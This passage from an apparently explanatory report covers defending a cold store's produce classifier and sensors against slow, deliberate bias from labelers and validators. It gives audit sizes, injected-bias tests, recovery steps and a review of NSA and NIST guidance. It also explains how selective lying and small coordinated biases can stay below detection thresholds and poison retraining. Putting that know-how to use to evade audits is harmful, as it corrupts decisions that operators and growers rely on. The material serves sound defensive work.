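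Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, estimate workers' reliability from how often pairs of them agree, ignoring the most extreme values. When they added corrupt workers to 17 real datasets, their method did best on 16. Without the corrupt workers, other methods did better on some of the datasets. The most harmful adversaries were right less than half the time, coordinated closely, and shared tasks with many other workers. The method's guarantee depends on how the company assigns the work. If few workers have tasks in common, even a small group might distort the result, so it helps to vary which workers label the same items.

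*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) looks for labelers whose answers don't fit the Dawid-Skene model. The method requires more than four honest labelers when there are two possible labels, and it could in principle work even if most labelers were dishonest. But it assumes that dishonest labelers can't see honest labelers' answers and don't behave as the model predicts. The shuffled group that Steinhardt and colleagues describe would break the second assumption.

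Selective lying is probably the greater danger in the cold store. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, added malicious workers to two real datasets and compared eight ways of combining answers. Dawid-Skene was among the most resistant methods when the malicious workers lied about everything, but among the most vulnerable when they lied only about chosen tasks. Their honest answers raised their reliability scores, so the method gave their lies more weight.

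Overall accuracy generally rose as more of these selective liars joined, because they labeled everything else correctly. A store that watched only its overall accuracy would see an improvement. A neural network and a form of majority voting that penalizes suspicious disagreement stayed more accurate on the targeted tasks. Collecting more answers per task also made both kinds of attack harder.

Numerical data is no safer from manipulation than labels. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) found that workers who submit carefully chosen values can greatly increase the error for the items they target, even when the system estimates each worker's reliability.

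### How many labels to check

The size of an audit depends on how small a bias it must find. The usual formula, for a test that falsely flags 5 percent of honest labelers and catches 80 percent of dishonest ones, is

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the normal error rate, p₁ is the rate the operator wants to detect, and n is the number of checked labels. If p₀ is 5 percent and p₁ is 8 percent, n is about 380, which is most of the 500 labels in a month. An ordinary labeler would make about 19 errors in 380 labels and the dishonest one about 30, so the operator would look more closely at anyone with more than 26.

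The operator can save work by counting only mistakes in the suspected direction. An ordinary labeler wrongly marks 2.5 percent of items spoiled, and the dishonest one wrongly marks 5.5 percent. The difference is still three points, but less ordinary error obscures it, so about 220 labels are enough to detect it. The operator has to choose the direction before looking at the results. Checking both directions separately, with the same overall false alarm rate, takes about 280 labels.

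Auditors need far fewer checks to catch a much cruder bias. For example, a labeler who wrongly rejected an extra tenth of all items would stand out after about 50.

These figures are for one labeler, and the store has forty. If all forty are honest, a 5 percent false-alarm rate flags two of them in an average month, and the chance of flagging at least one is 87 percent. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the operator can divide the rate by forty and allow each labeler only a 0.125 percent chance of a false alarm. The audit then has to be more than twice as large:

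| What the operator counts | 5% false alarms for each labeler | 5% for all forty together |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes (8% against 5%) | 380 labels each | 870 labels each |
| Fresh items marked spoiled (5.5% against 2.5%) | 220 labels each | 490 labels each |

The formula slightly understates the number of labels needed for such a strict test, so 600 is safer than 490. No labeler produces 600 labels in a month, but the operator can pool several months. Checking 100 labels per person per month gives 600 after half a year. This requires 4,000 checks a month, a fifth of everything the store labels, and the dishonest labeler has added 90 wrong labels by then. Pooling also works badly if the labeler cheats for one month and then stops. An operator who tests the growing total every month needs a stricter limit, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

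Checking in two stages takes about 10,000 checks, compared with 24,000 for checking 600 labels from everyone. The operator first checks 220 labels from each person, which should flag about two honest labelers and, four times in five, the dishonest one. It then checks all 500 labels from a new month's work by each person it flagged, using a test with a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent. The probability that an honest labeler fails both tests by chance is 0.125 percent, the same as before. The dishonest labeler fails both about three times in four.

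Random checks across all the produce can still miss a narrow bias. Suppose the store assigns items at random, so each labeler sees about 25 pears a month, and one labeler wrongly rejects five extra pears. Those five are only 1 percent of the labeler's work, and the general audit would need to check about 1,700 labels to detect the bias. If the operator checks all 25 pears, the dishonest labeler will have at least three wrong rejections about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for an honest one. So it is worth using part of the audit to check the decisions where someone could gain from a bias.

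### Testing the whole operation with a known bias

Even if each check works, a small bias may get past all of them. The operator can test for this without risking real produce by adding a known small bias to a copy of the operation and seeing which alarms sound. The copy uses recorded readings, labels and approvals, together with a model of how the store warms and cools, so that a change in the cooling affects later readings.

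The managers should first decide how large a shift the store can tolerate, and write it down before the test so that the result doesn't influence what they consider acceptable. Suppose they decide that a bias may increase the number of discarded pallets by at most 5 percent. With the limit of 8 °C, a 5 percent increase corresponds to a rise of about 0.02 °C in the mean reading, which three validators could cause by adding 0.14 °C each.

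The operator then adds 0.14 °C to three validators' readings in the copy and compares each pallet's result with and without the bias. About 11 of 10,000 pallets should change from accepted to discarded. This is much more precise than watching the live discard rate because both versions use the same pallets. The CUSUM set up earlier should raise an alarm after about 200 readings on average, or 17 hours. It might take longer to detect a lasting bias of 0.1 °C, but that bias would increase discards by less than 4 percent. The alarm is sensitive enough for the limit the managers chose, as long as the prediction doesn't follow the biased readings.

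Label checks take longer, so the test has to include the harm done while they run. If the audit takes six months, the operator should repeat the earlier retraining experiment with 90 wrong labels. If the classifier's verdicts change more than the managers can tolerate, the audit is too slow, however accurate it is.

A full set of tests might look like this:

| Bias added to the copy | Decision to compare | Check that should find it |
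|---|---|---|
| Three validators add 0.14 °C | Pallets discarded | Each validator's CUSUM |
| One labeler wrongly rejects 15 extra items a month | Crates rejected | Two-stage audit |
| One labeler wrongly rejects five extra pears a month | Pears rejected | Separate check of pears |
| One confirmer approves everything | Bad disposals approved | Invented proposals with known answers |
| Small biases in readings and labels at once | All produce thrown away | Any of the above |

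Some tests should combine several biases, because each can stay below its own alarm while their effects add up. The people who watch the alarms should not know when a test is running, and some runs should contain no bias so that the operator can also count false alarms. The most useful result is the largest change in decisions that no alarm caught. If that change is larger than the operator can tolerate, the operator needs to improve the checks or rely less on the source.

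### What to do when a check finds something

If the alarm for one validator sounds, the operator should first confirm the problem with a trusted measurement, such as a calibrated thermometer placed beside the suspect one. For a labeler, this means having someone else judge a fresh sample of the labels without knowing who made them. The sample should be new because the first may have looked bad by chance.

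The operator should next freeze retraining and the weekly recalibration, because both turn a temporary bias into a lasting one. If confirmation won't come before the next retraining, the operator should postpone the retraining at once. A week's delay does little harm, because the store can keep using the existing model.

Then the operator reduces the source's weight. Leaving three thermometers out of the mean raises its typical random error only from 0.11 to 0.12 °C, so the store can exclude them on fairly weak evidence. It should keep recording the three validators' readings without using them, because a longer record will help show whether the suspicion was right. A suspected labeler can also keep working while others label the same items.

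Once the source is contained, the operator can trace the decisions it affected, provided a log links each decision to the readings, labels and model version behind it. The operator estimates when the bias began, removes the suspect input from that date on, and reruns the decisions. In the pallet example, about one in eight discarded pallets was discarded by mistake. The store can't recover that produce, but it can compensate the growers. If the bias had instead made readings too low, tracing would be urgent, because warm pallets might already have reached the shops.

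Last, the operator should remove or relabel the suspect's items and retrain from a model saved before the bias began. Continuing to train the biased model on clean data is riskier, since Souly and colleagues found that backdoors faded only slowly that way. Six months of one person's work is 3,000 labels out of 120,000, so the operator could remove them all and still have plenty. Before using the new model, the operator should test it on trusted labels and repeat the end-to-end test with the bias that was missed.

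### Error, honest difference or intent

An audit can show that someone's labels lean one way, but not why. Some people make careless mistakes, which usually go in both directions and decrease with training. Others read the rules differently. One labeler may count a bruised pear as spoiled because a former employer did, and will apply that standard to every grower's fruit. The store can often separate these cases by explaining the rule with examples, then checking new labels from everyone.

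The bias is more likely to be intentional if it appears only where the person would gain, returns after the explanation, or disappears when the person knows about a check. Even then, the evidence is indirect, as it was with the LIBOR submissions.

False accusations are a serious risk because most contributors are honest. If exactly one of the forty labelers is dishonest, the first-stage audit flags on average about 1.95 honest people and 0.8 dishonest ones, so only 29 percent of those flagged are dishonest. After the second stage, about 94 percent of those still flagged are dishonest, but this drops to about 60 percent if only one store in ten has such a labeler. Even these figures count every raised error rate as dishonesty, when some of the people flagged will have misunderstood a rule.

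A wrong accusation can lead to someone losing their job, and honest colleagues may start labeling to please the auditor instead of reporting what they see. Checco and colleagues point out that on labeling platforms, the company alone decides whose work is good enough. So the more a response could harm someone, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A single alarm justifies temporarily giving the person's labels less weight, which the store can reverse without telling anyone that the person is a suspect. Dismissal should require repeated findings, evidence of a motive or coordination, and a chance for the person to see the disputed items and reply. The store can protect the produce before deciding whether to dismiss anyone, because the correction is the same whether or not the bias was deliberate.

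### What official guidance recommends

The most practical official advice is *AI Data Security* (version 1.0, May 2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends keeping an unalterable record of data changes, each signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its certificate check before training, the operator should abort training and audit it. Such a record would make it much easier to trace affected decisions and restore clean data, but it wouldn't show whether a signed label is correct.

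The guidance is weakest on slow bias. It advises operators that gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, the natural change in a system's inputs over time, and that abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. This may be true on average, since seasonal changes are more common than cheating by labelers. But if the cold store used this rule to decide what to investigate, it would dismiss all the biases described here. Regular retraining on current data, the recommended remedy for drift, would then teach the model the bias.

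Some of the other advice also works better against crude attacks than against small, consistent biases. The NSA suggests removing statistically unusual data, but a false "spoiled" label wouldn't stand out because "spoiled" is an ordinary label. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, which helps against a consistent bias only if the new labels come from honest people and cover the same doubtful items. It recommends regular audits of training data for statistical bias but gives no sample sizes or method for comparing individual contributors. It acknowledges that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against.

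Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST is meant to give researchers and companies a common language for attacks and defenses. The OECD's list of AI policies still included the March 2025 edition in May 2026. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, so an operator can use it to check whether the list of injected biases misses any obvious kind of attacker. The operator still has to work out the tolerated shift and the size of the audit from its own figures.

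The store could follow both documents and change one rule. When readings or labels drift slowly, the operator would check them against a trusted measurement before retraining. If the trusted thermometer or the cut fruit shows the same change, the drift is real and the model should learn it. If not, the operator has found a bias and can start by freezing the retraining.
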